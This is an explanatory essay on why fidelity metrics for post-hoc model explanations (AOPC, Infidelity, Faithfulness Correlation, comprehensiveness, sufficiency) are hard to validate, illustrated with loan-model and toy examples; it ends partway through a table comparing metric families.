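# Why fidelity metrics for post-hoc explanations are hard to validate, and what tests of the metrics have found

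## What a fidelity metric measures and how it is computed

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. People use these explanations when the model, typically a neural network, has too many interacting parts for anyone to follow its reasoning directly. A fidelity metric is a formula that scores how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. In *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications on scoring explanations automatically and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. The groups cover seven properties, one of which is fidelity.

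A bank might refuse a loan because its model gives the applicant too high a probability of default. The model computes this probability from a row of numbers describing the application (income, existing debt, length of credit history, recent missed payments). In the United States, the bank must then give the applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses this requirement as its case study. If the model is a neural network, bank staff can't look up the reasons and have to run an explanation method to get them.

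The result usually takes one of two forms. A feature attribution gives every input feature a number for its importance to this one output. For example, it might give missed payments 0.20, debt 0.12, length of credit history 0.01 and income −0.05, where the minus sign means that income lowered the predicted risk. A rationale is a subset of the features without numbers, such as missed payments and debt. To apply a metric designed for rationales to an attribution, researchers often turn the attribution into a rationale by keeping the k features with the highest numbers. Features can be columns in a table, pixels in an image, or words or word fragments (tokens) in a text. An attribution over pixels is called a heatmap or saliency map.

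Three explanation methods come up often. LIME queries the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. SHAP uses Shapley values, from game theory, to give each feature a number equal to the average change in output from adding that feature to the possible combinations of the others. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) along a path from a neutral baseline input to the actual one. The three methods can give different numbers for the same loan application, and fidelity metrics are meant to give the bank a way to choose between them.

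### Fidelity, plausibility and accuracy

Fidelity is agreement between the explanation and the model. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* as how well an explanation represents the process by which the model turned a given input into its output. Many papers call this property "faithfulness", which is why the word appears in the names of several metrics.

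Plausibility is agreement between the explanation and what a person expects. Suppose the bank's model refused the applicant almost entirely because of her postcode. A loan officer would accept an explanation that lists high debt, though it is false of the model, and might well mistake the faithful explanation, which lists the postcode, for a software error. For this reason, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, scores plausibility and faithfulness separately. It measures plausibility as the overlap between a model's rationale and the passages that human annotators marked as supporting the correct answer. This overlap does not show whether the model used those passages.

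Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) write in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a heatmap represents the classifier's view and doesn't need to match human intuition or the outline of the object. They compare heatmaps for a handwritten 3. One highlights the whole digit, which looks sensible, but most of those pixels would also be there in an 8. A 3 differs from an 8 partly because it has no stroke on the left, so a faithful heatmap may have to mark empty background.

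Judging a heatmap by eye is therefore ambiguous, and Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish four cases. If the heatmap looks wrong, either the explanation method failed on a sound model or it worked properly on a flawed one. If it looks right, either both are sound or both have flaws that happen to cancel out. Visual plausibility leads to the correct conclusion in only one of the four cases.

Fidelity is separate from the model's own accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) distinguishes evaluating the model, which an analyst can do by comparing predictions with known labels, from evaluating the explanation, for which no such labels usually exist. A faithful explanation of a bad model accurately describes its bad reasoning, so a classifier that guesses at random should yield random heatmaps. In practice, though, fidelity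 scores can be hard to separate from model performance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Samek and colleagues found that the fidelity score of a network's heatmaps tracked the network's performance during training. A difference in fidelity scores between two models may therefore come from the models rather than the explanations.

"Fidelity" also has an older meaning that can mislead readers of the literature. Before attributions became common, a standard way to explain a complex model was to train a simpler one, a surrogate, to imitate it. Yang and colleagues describe a study that fitted gradient-boosted trees to a neural network and read off the trees' feature importances. Here fidelity means how closely the surrogate's predictions agree with the original's, and *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) still gives surrogates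 as the main context for the term. This agreement is easy to measure because both sets of predictions are available. It is also a weaker property, because a surrogate can make the same predictions in a different way, and Yang and colleagues observe that surrogates usually do. A report of "95% fidelity" probably uses this older sense, and none of the metrics below produces a percentage of that kind.

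### Removing features in order of importance

The correct attribution for a model's decision, such as refusing a loan, is almost never known, so an explanation usually can't be scored by comparing it with the right answer. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) describes the usual alternative, which is to remove features from the input, measure how much the model's output changes, and treat the size of the change as a proxy for the features' true importance. Nearly every metric in common use is a version of this method.

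Most models accept only complete inputs, so "removing" a feature needs a definition. An analyst can delete words from a text, but removing a feature from an image or a table row means replacing it with something else, such as black, noise, the average over the training data or the value from a reference input. The altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data (out-of-distribution), which is a serious problem for this whole family of metrics.

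The simplest version is pixel flipping, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for black-and-white images. The analyst ranks the pixels from highest to lowest attribution, then flips them one at a time in that order, from black to white or the reverse, and records the model's output after each flip. If the ranking is right, the output should drop sharply after the first few flips. The analyst plots the output against the number of flips, and a small area under the curve indicates a faithful explanation.

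Samek and colleagues extended the procedure to colour photographs, where a pixel has no opposite to flip to and where one pixel out of many thousands hardly matters. Their version, region perturbation, replaces a square of 9 × 9 pixels at each step with random colours. They call the order "most relevant first", and they score the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum, for k = 0 to L, of (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), averaged over all images

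Here f is the model's score for the class it originally predicted, x⁽⁰⁾ is the untouched image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, and L is the number of removals. AOPC is the average drop in the score across the starting point, where the drop is zero, and the L removals. A higher AOPC is better. Some later studies also remove the least relevant features first, in which case a faithful explanation should give a small drop.

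In their own experiments Samek and colleagues removed 100 regions from each of 5,040 images per dataset, about 15.7% of each image, and repeated the random replacement ten times. They compared three explanation methods with a random ordering of regions. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output score back through the network's layers until it reaches the pixels, had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Sensitivity maps, which use the size of the gradient, did worse than the random ordering on one of them. (Bach, who had led the proposal of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, was a co-author. The paper argues that the metric does not favour the method, on the ground that the removal test makes no use of the conservation rule behind it.)

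AOPC depends only on the order of the features, so the score is the same whether an attribution rates a feature slightly higher than the next one or a thousand times higher. This may be good enough for a heatmap that shows an engineer where to look, but it is less satisfactory when someone wants to use the attribution values themselves.

### Comparing attributions with changes in the output

Another family of metrics does use the numbers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed features, measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlated the drops with the attributions. They described this in prose; Tomsett and colleagues write it as a formula, with features removed one at a time:

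Faithfulness Estimate = the correlation, over features i, between φᵢ and f(x) − f(x with feature i removed)

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The name is a later one: Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola just call the property faithfulness, while *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the metric as Faithfulness Estimate. The correlation is Pearson's, so it runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the drops rise in exact proportion to the attributions, give or take a constant.

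One-at-a-time removal can miss features that back each other up. If a loan model would refuse the applicant on missed payments alone or on debt alone, removing either of them changes little. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, remove several features together:

Faithfulness Correlation = the correlation, over subsets S of a fixed size, between the sum of φᵢ for i in S and f(x) − f(x with S set to baseline values)

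The analyst chooses the subset size and the baseline. For the baseline, Bhatt and colleagues mention an input on which the model's output is near zero, the mean of the training data, and values from a generative model. They draw subsets at random instead of trying them all, because the number of subsets grows quickly with the number of features (20 features already have 15,504 subsets of size five). They acknowledge that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate.

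Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error. They treat the attribution as a forecast of how far the output will move under a given change to the input, and they penalise the forecast's misses:

Infidelity = the average, over perturbations I, of (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

The perturbation I lists the amount to subtract from each feature and is drawn from a distribution the analyst specifies. The product φ·I is the predicted drop, computed by multiplying each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and adding up the results. The bracketed difference is the actual drop. A lower score is better and zero is perfect, but the score has no upper limit.

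Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known explanation methods minimise Infidelity, each for a different distribution of the perturbation I. As changes to single features shrink towards zero, the best explanation approaches the plain gradient. Setting single features to zero leads to occlusion, a method that blanks out one feature at a time. A particular weighting over subsets of features leads to Shapley values. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which method scores best. For images, they suggest removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses very little information while the neighbouring pixels remain.

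Infidelity also has to be computed on attributions in the right units. Some methods report a rate of change, as the gradient does, and others report a contribution, the total amount by which the feature moved the output away from the baseline. Yeh and colleagues call these local and global attributions and recommend comparing them separately. The infidelity formula above takes rates, since it multiplies by the size of the change itself, while Faithfulness Correlation takes contributions. Multiplying a rate by the feature's distance from the baseline converts it to a contribution. When the baseline is zero, that distance is the feature's value.

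### Scoring a rationale

A rationale has no numbers to correlate with anything, so its metrics have to work from the set alone. DeYoung and colleagues propose two. Write R for the rationale:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both use the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that probability when the analyst deletes the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the analyst keeps only the rationale, so lower is better, even though the name suggests the opposite. Suppose a model classes a film review as negative with probability 0.9 and the rationale is the phrase "a tedious mess". If deleting the phrase lowers the probability to 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If the phrase alone gives 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05.

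A rationale consisting of the entire review would get a perfect sufficiency score of zero, because nothing has gone missing. Comparisons are only fair between rationales of similar length. For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues deal with this by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and averaging. They offer the two metrics as a starting point and do not claim that these are the best available; how to measure faithfulness is, in their words, "an open question". (The name is also not exclusive. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* defines a different "sufficiency", namely the extent to which two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction.)

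### A model simple enough to score by hand

Suppose a model with three features computes the score 3a + 2b + c, and we give it an input where a, b and c all equal 1, so the score is 6. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Feature a contributes 3, b contributes 2 and c contributes 1, so the correct attribution here, (3, 2, 1), is not in dispute.

Its Infidelity is zero under any perturbation. If the analyst subtracts I₁, I₂ and I₃ from a, b and c, the score falls by 3I₁ + 2I₂ + I₃, which equals φ·I.

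To compute AOPC, an analyst removes the features in the order the attribution ranks them and averages the drops in the score, including the zero before any removal. The score drops by 3 without a, by 5 without a and b, and by 6 without all three, so AOPC is (0 + 3 + 5 + 6)/4 = 3.5. In the reverse order the drops are 1, 3 and 6, and AOPC is (0 + 1 + 3 + 6)/4 = 2.5. Random orders give 3.0 on average.

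The table also includes three wrong attributions, two that rank the features in the right order and one that reverses it. Faithfulness Correlation uses subsets of two features, and Infidelity removes one feature at a time, with each feature equally likely to be removed.

| Attribution for (a, b, c) | AOPC (higher is better) | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
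|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (30, 20, 10) | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 378 |
| (100, 2, 1) | 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3,136 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 2.5 | −1 | −1 | 2.67 |

AOPC is the same for the first three rows. The correlations distinguish (100, 2, 1) from the others but give a perfect score to an attribution ten times too large. Infidelity penalizes the wrong scale, but it rates the exactly reversed attribution as far better than the oversized one, which has the right proportions. So even on this model, the metrics disagree about which of two explanations is better.

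The choice of perturbation also affects the score. Suppose the analyst computes Infidelity from a single perturbation that removes all three features together. The actual drop is 6, so any attribution whose values sum to 6 gets a perfect score of zero, including (0, 0, 6), which gives all the credit to the least important feature.

For the rationale metrics, we divide the score by 6 so that it lies between 0 and 1 like a probability. The rationale {a} then has a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.5, while {c} has 0.17 and 0.83, so {a} does better on both metrics. On this model, the two metrics always rank rationales the same way, because the score lost by removing a rationale equals the score the rationale produces alone, and the two values therefore add up to 1. This no longer holds when features interact, as they do in any model that needs a post-hoc explanation.

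Units matter once the inputs differ from 1. If a is 2, the score is 9 and removing a lowers it by 6. The rates of change are still (3, 2, 1) and their Infidelity is still zero, but the contributions are now (6, 2, 1). An analyst who puts the rates into the Faithfulness Estimate without converting them to contributions gets 0.94 instead of a perfect 1, even though the rates are correct.

AOPC has no fixed maximum. The 3.5 above is the best possible result for this model and input, but the same explanation would score 7 if the model's weights were doubled, or 1.5 if only one removal were made. If the model's output is a probability, AOPC stays below 1, but the best attainable value still varies with the input and the number of steps. An AOPC of 0.4 therefore means little without a comparison on the same model, inputs and removal procedure, which is why Samek and colleagues plotted their results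 relative to a random ordering.

Scores can also mislead because higher is better on some metrics and lower is better on others. If the analyst averages the remaining scores along the curve, as in pixel flipping, instead of the drops, the correct order gives (6 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.5 and the reverse order gives 3.5, so the two values swap and the lower one is better. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that pixel flipping returns an area and Faithfulness Correlation returns a correlation coefficient, so their scores differ in range and in whether a higher score is better.

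Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the fidelity of an explanation method from the fidelity of an individual explanation. Most published scores are means over hundreds or thousands of inputs, so they describe the method. A method with a good mean can still score poorly on the explanation given to the applicant who was refused a loan.

### Reliability and validity

A fidelity metric can itself be flawed. Hedström and colleagues call the testing of metrics meta-evaluation. Like Tomsett and colleagues, they distinguish between reliability and validity, as is standard in psychological testing. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results under conditions that should make no difference, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, in this case fidelity.

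A metric can easily be reliable without being valid. Alongside AOPC, Samek and colleagues recorded the file size of each heatmap as a compressed image, which is a reasonable rough measure of its complexity. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation heatmaps averaged 154 or 155 kilobytes on each of the three datasets, while sensitivity maps averaged 177 to 183, and the Layer-wise Relevance Propagation file was smaller for almost every image. If someone used file size to measure fidelity instead, it would be very consistent, because it would return the same value every time and rank these methods the same way on nearly every image. But it would also give its best score to a completely blank heatmap, whatever the model had done.

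Tomsett and colleagues point out that a valid metric must be reliable. The fidelity of a given explanation to a given model is fixed, so a metric whose score varies for the same explanation and model cannot be measuring it. Failing a consistency test is therefore evidence against a metric's validity, but a metric can pass and still be invalid.

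## Why a score for an uncheckable explanation cannot be checked either

A bank can check its model's predictions but not the explanations of them. Hedström and colleagues argue that any score for the explanations cannot be checked either, a problem they call the Challenge of Unverifiability. Their argument has three steps.

The bank can compare the model's predictions with its records of who defaulted, but it has no record of the correct attribution for any prediction. A fidelity metric gives the unchecked attribution a score, say 0.7. To check that score, the bank would have to know how faithful the attribution really is, which again depends on the correct attribution.

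Hedström and colleagues draw this problem as a graph, with arrows running from the data and the model to the explanation, and from the explanation to the score. The data and the model can be checked against labels, but the explanation can't. Uncertainty about the explanation carries over to the score, so the score can't be verified either. They conclude that without ground truth nobody can determine a metric's validity, although researchers can still study its reliability.

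The metric's inputs are known, because the attribution is a list of numbers and the model returns an output for any altered application. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get 0.7 again, apart from variation due to random sampling. But the bank can't check whether 0.7 measures fidelity. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) defines fidelity as the distance between the real explanation and the one that the explanation method produces. A metric is a proxy for that distance. For a neural network the real explanation is missing, so there is no true distance to compare the proxy with.

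The correct explanation is missing even though the bank has every weight in its model and could trace every multiplication. The bank has no agreed way to condense those weights and multiplications into one number for debt and another for missed payments. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a deep network is a black box because its calculation is too complicated for people to understand, not because they lack access to it.

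Ju and colleagues suspect that a strictly accurate metric is a "unicorn" that nobody will ever find. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone solves this problem. But the case against the metrics combines three separate problems, which don't all have the same remedy.

### No correct explanation to compare with

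A human explanation is an unreliable substitute for the correct one, because the model may not use the information a person would. Ju and colleagues trained a language model on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short texts, and then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the items, so it evidently didn't need the question for many of them, although a person explaining an answer would start there.

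Wang and Wang show that a human standard can mislead badly. They trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits and scored its explanations with the Pointing Game, which checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution falls on the object that people marked. Then they changed the weight on the top-left pixel so that this pixel always had the highest attribution. The change added the same amount to every class's score, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%, even though the explanations came straight from the model's weights and were correct both times.

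Expert review has the same weakness. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) studies classifiers for chest X-rays and, given the flaws in fidelity metrics, proposes that a physician certify each explanation before the patient hears the result. This may be good clinical practice, but the physician can certify only that the explanation is medically plausible, not that it is faithful to the classifier.

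Agreement between several explanation methods doesn't help much either. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) notes that explanations shared by different methods are usually robust but don't always reflect the truth about the network. Artificial datasets, in which the researcher decides which features determine the label, come closer to providing a ground truth. But Hedström and colleagues warn that the model may still have learned to use something else, and that only perfect knowledge of the model would give a true ground-truth explanation.

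Even when a model is fully known, more than one explanation may count as correct. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) reports that researchers commonly take a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation of every input. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) objects that gradients, which for a linear model are the coefficients, are the wrong standard for methods that divide the output among the features. Other researchers use Shapley values or the features' actual effects. In the model 3a + 2b + c, for example, the coefficients can differ from the features' contributions to the output without either being wrong.

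### Metrics that repeat the explanation method

The second problem, according to Ju and colleagues, is that metrics like AOPC treat one attribution method as the ground truth for another. They observe that AOPC becomes leave-one-out if it deletes only a single word. Leave-one-out is itself an explanation method, which deletes each feature in turn and uses the drop in the output as that feature's attribution. This problem would remain even if everyone agreed on what a correct explanation is.

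The Faithfulness Estimate overlaps completely with leave-one-out, because the drops it compares with the attributions are the leave-one-out attributions. Leave-one-out therefore gets a perfect 1 on any model, as long as the method and the metric remove features in the same way and the drops aren't all equal.

This matters when the shared operation is misleading. Suppose a loan model adds 1 to the risk score if an applicant has missed payments, high debt or both, and 0.1 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three has a score of 1.1 and is refused. Removing just missed payments or just high debt doesn't change the score, because the other still adds the 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives (0, 0, 0.1), attributing the refusal entirely to the short credit history. Its Faithfulness Estimate is 1, the best possible score. SHAP's attribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), which most people would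 consider far more sensible, but it gets −1, the worst possible score. If the analyst uses Faithfulness Correlation instead and removes two features at a time, leave-one-out gets −1 and SHAP gets 1.

Ju and colleagues produced a similar reversal on a real network, a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They compared leave-one-out with two other explanation methods. Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives from a language model, and HEDGE scores a stretch of text by blanking out the other words. The table gives each method's AOPC scores under three ways of altering the text (higher is better).

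| Explanation method | Delete important words | Replace important words with likely alternatives | Blank out unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best when the metric alters the text the way the method does. Ju and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the area under the curve instead of AOPC. The results come from one dataset and one model, and Marg's lead of 0.013 is small. Still, it would be hard to pick a best method from this table without first deciding which alteration is right.

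Ju and colleagues conclude that these metrics measure similarity between two attribution methods instead of faithfulness. I think this conclusion is too strong for metrics that remove many features together. Leave-one-out never computes the effect of deleting a fifth of the words at once, so its win in the first column wasn't guaranteed.

A metric can also overlap only partly with the explanation method it scores. Manna and Sett object to scoring LIME with metrics that remove features in sequence, because LIME and these metrics both alter the input and observe the output.

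In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) worry that explanation methods rationalise a model's output instead of describing how the model reached it. They measure this with a two-part score. The part for faithfulness masks each feature, records the change in the output and averages the changes, weighted by the attributions. Their remedy adds perturbation checks to existing explanation methods, and they prove that it improves explanations within their own framework. The proof therefore depends on the score being valid, which brings back the original problem. The faithfulness part can rank a wrong attribution above the correct one, because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value. For the model 3a + 2b + c with every input at 1, the correct attribution (3, 2, 1) gets 2.33, while (1, 0, 0), which ignores two of the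 three features, gets 3. Tan and colleagues also define a direct comparison with known answers for synthetic data, which avoids the circularity.

### Metrics judged by the methods they favour

Giving high scores to good explanation methods is weak evidence that a metric works, because researchers usually call a method good when it has scored well on some other metric. Wang and Wang complain that many metrics began as by-products, which researchers introduced to show the advantages of their own explanation techniques. Pixel flipping, for instance, first appeared in the paper that proposed Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. A metric with this history isn't necessarily wrong, and it doesn't always give the best score to the method it was introduced with. In the experiment by Ju and colleagues, HEDGE came last on the deletion metric from its own paper.

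Comparing a new metric with established ones can't show that it is valid either. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes building a predictor from the explanation and testing it on new data, and then correlates the resulting rankings with those of five existing metrics. The comparison can show whether the new metric adds anything, which is its stated purpose. But a high correlation could mean that both metrics are right or that they share a flaw, and a low one leaves open which of the two is wrong.

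It is hard to criticise a metric without relying on a prior judgement of the explanations it scores. Wang and Wang fault pixel flipping because, on a standard image classifier, masking random pixels at first lowered the output faster than masking the pixels chosen by Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heatmaps from a network's later layers. They say this does not imply that random attribution is the better explanation. They are probably right, but when sensitivity maps lost to a random ordering in Samek's experiments, the result was counted against the maps. Whether such a result discredits the method or the metric depends on which one the reader trusted beforehand.

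Wang and Wang have better evidence from another test, in which they masked random pixels within the area that Grad-CAM rated highest. The output fell faster than with either Grad-CAM or fully random masking, which suggests that scattered holes damage the network's output regardless of what they cover. This finding is about how the metric works, so it doesn't depend on Grad-CAM's reputation.

### The regress of trust

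Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe how each addition meant to make a system more transparent also makes it more complicated and gives the user something else to trust. With only a neural network, the user must trust the model. An explanation method is supposed to reduce the need for trust, but the user must then trust the method as well. A fidelity metric is supposed to justify trust in the method, but it is a third thing the user must trust.

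Miró-Nicolau and colleagues propose verifying the metric, but verification also requires assumptions. They criticise consistency tests for relying on axioms about how a good metric behaves, because different researchers have proposed different axioms. Their own benchmark, which uses decision trees, assumes that the importance values they calculate from a tree are correct.

The regress is a practical problem even if it ends somewhere, but it shows only that each component needs trust, not how much trust each one deserves. If a metric reliably caught attributions that had nothing to do with the model, a bank would be better off using it than having no metric, even if nobody could prove the metric valid in general. The question is whether anyone can get evidence that a metric does this reliably.

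### Calibrating a metric on known cases

Researchers can test a fidelity metric on models whose reasoning they know, see how often its scores are correct, and then use it on a neural network. Laboratories similarly trust a balance to weigh unknown samples because it gave correct readings for reference weights.

I think this reply defeats the strongest version of the Challenge of Unverifiability. Nobody can directly check a score for an explanation of an opaque network, but that doesn't rule out learning about the metric's validity, because the metric is a formula that can also be applied to transparent models.

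This reply works only if the metric behaves the same way on both kinds of model. We can expect that of a balance because gravity acts the same way on the sample and the reference weight. Fidelity metrics have no comparable theory behind them, and there are specific reasons for doubt. Wang and Wang accept that pixel flipping is faithful for linear models, provided that the analyst tracks the model's score instead of its accuracy and the attributions are contributions. It is faithful there because features in a linear model act independently, which isn't true of deep networks. Similarly, the Faithfulness Estimate passes on the toy model 3a + 2b + c, where it gives the correct attribution a perfect 1. But on the loan model, in which either missed payments or debt is enough, it also gives 1 to leave-one-out's misleading attribution.

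Known models can also differ from neural networks in less obvious ways. The decision trees that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained on images based their predictions on a few pixels scattered across the picture, whereas heatmaps for image networks usually highlight compact regions. A metric could easily work better on one pattern than on the other. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) warns more generally that results on datasets with known ground truth don't necessarily carry over to the real dataset of interest.

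A little evidence points the other way. Hedström and colleagues compared three image networks, one with a conventional design and two transformers, and found that the metrics they tested had similar strengths and weaknesses on all three. But these metrics measured localisation (whether the heatmap falls on the marked object) and complexity, not fidelity. All three networks were also opaque, so the comparison did not test whether a metric behaves the same on an opaque model as on a transparent one.

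Because of this assumption, failures are more informative than passes. If a metric fails on a simple known model, we can't say it works on models in general, though it might still work on some networks. A pass is evidence only that the metric works on models like the ones in the test. The best remedy is probably to calibrate metrics on known models with the features people worry about, such as interactions and redundant inputs.

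Calibrating a metric also requires agreement on what it measures. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified, because an attribution or a rationale doesn't by itself determine what is being claimed. A rationale for a loan refusal that lists missed payments and debt could mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. On this view, the correct explanation is undefined until someone decides what the explanation is supposed to claim.

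Suppose the bank claims only that replacing these two values with those of a typical approved applicant would lower the predicted risk by 0.3. It can check this by making the replacement and rerunning the model, without a ground-truth explanation or calibration. Checking becomes difficult again when the bank presents the result as the reason for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues stress that measuring a requirement reliably doesn't show that someone specified it appropriately.

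### How researchers test metrics without the answer

Researchers have tried five main ways to work around the lack of a known correct explanation. The most cautious is formal comparison, which doesn't try to determine which explanation is right. Researchers work out from the formulas which explanations score well on each metric, and can prove that two metrics sometimes give opposite results. Such a proof shows that the metrics measure different things, but not which of them, if either, measures fidelity.

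Consistency tests check a metric against a requirement that any valid metric should meet, instead of against a correct answer. Hedström and colleagues keep the explanation method and the metric fixed and alter only the data or the model, because they can observe how those changes affect predictions. If the prediction stays the same, they count the alteration as minor and expect similar scores. Ju and colleagues built a classifier that first selects a few words and then uses only those to make its prediction, which makes part of its reasoning visible. They then searched for rewordings that kept the prediction but changed the selection. For 31.8% of the sentences, replacing 10% of the words could produce a selection that had no overlap with the original one. The reasoning can therefore change when the prediction does not, which is some reason for caution about the consistency test, although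 random noise would presumably cause this less often than a deliberate search.

Tests on models with known reasoning put the calibration reply into practice. They are the only tests that compare a metric with something like the right answer, but they also rely most heavily on the assumption that results transfer to models whose reasoning is unknown.

Some researchers test metrics on pairs of explanations, one of which is worse by construction, for example because it is random. They only need to know which of the two is better, not the full ground-truth explanation. They can run the test on the opaque network itself, which reduces the transfer problem. But a metric that distinguishes a serious explanation from a random one may still not show whether SHAP or Integrated Gradients is better, and the bank has to choose between those two.

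The last approach is to change the metric's procedure, for instance by replacing deleted words with something else, while keeping the model and the explanations the same. The explanations' fidelity to the original model can't have changed, so if the ranking of methods changes, the procedure must have caused it. The comparison by Ju and colleagues is a test of this kind. Such a test can show that a metric depends on an arbitrary choice even when nobody knows the correct explanation, but a stable ranking could still be wrong.

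## How metrics of the same property come to rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Ties and differences in scale don't count as conflicts. Because a single case is enough, the definition doesn't establish how often the metrics conflict on real models.

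Suppose a model's score is 0.6 if feature a, feature b or both are present, plus 0.3 if feature c is present. In a loan model, a might be missed payments, b high debt, and c a short credit history. An input with all three features scores 0.9. The table compares the rationales {a} and {c} for this input.

| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
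|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | **0.3** | 0.9 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.3** |

Keeping only a preserves most of the score, but deleting a changes nothing, because b still supplies the 0.6. Keeping only c preserves just a third of the score, but deleting c lowers it, because no other feature can replace c. Sufficiency therefore ranks {a} above {c}, while comprehensiveness ranks {c} above {a}. The metrics also disagree about longer rationales: {a, c} has better sufficiency than {a, b} (0 against 0.3, where lower is better) but worse comprehensiveness (0.3 against 0.6, where higher is better).

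Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model on which Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different one of three attributions first. The model's score is 20 with every feature present, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
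|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | {1, 2} | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | {2, 3} | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) matches the effects of single removals exactly, so its Infidelity is zero when the metric removes one feature at a time. But features 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1 out of 20, so the attribution ranks last on sufficiency. The model is fairly ordinary, in that adding a feature to an input never lowers its score.

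### Comparisons, assessments and aggregation

To locate the source of these reversals, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faithfulness of an explanation = 𝒜, over comparisons ω, of ℓ(ω)

Each comparison ω pairs the original input x with an altered input x′. The assessment ℓ uses the model's two scores, f(x) and f(x′), to measure how well the model's response fits the explanation. The aggregation rule 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them. Infidelity, for example, compares x with x − I for randomly drawn perturbations I. Its assessment is the squared gap between the predicted and actual drops in the model's score, negated so that higher is better, and its aggregation rule is the mean. Shanklin and colleagues accept a rewriting of a metric in this form only if it ranks every pair of explanations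 as the original metric does.

They sort the eight metrics into three families. Correspondence metrics test whether the attribution values predict or track changes in the score. Dependence metrics test whether the score changes when the analyst disturbs the features the explanation names. Metrics of retained support and invariance test whether those features keep the score high by themselves, or whether the score stays the same when the analyst disturbs all the others.

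Prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds noise to the top-ranked features and measures how far the prediction moves in either direction. Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the same to the remaining features. Insertion AUC starts from a blurred copy of an image, restores pixels in order of attribution and measures how quickly the model's score recovers.

| Family | Metric | Altered input | Response that favours the explanation | Aggregation |
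|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random perturbation subtracted | Drop close to the predicted drop | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness Correlation | Random subset set to baseline values | Larger drops where attributions sum to more | Correlation |
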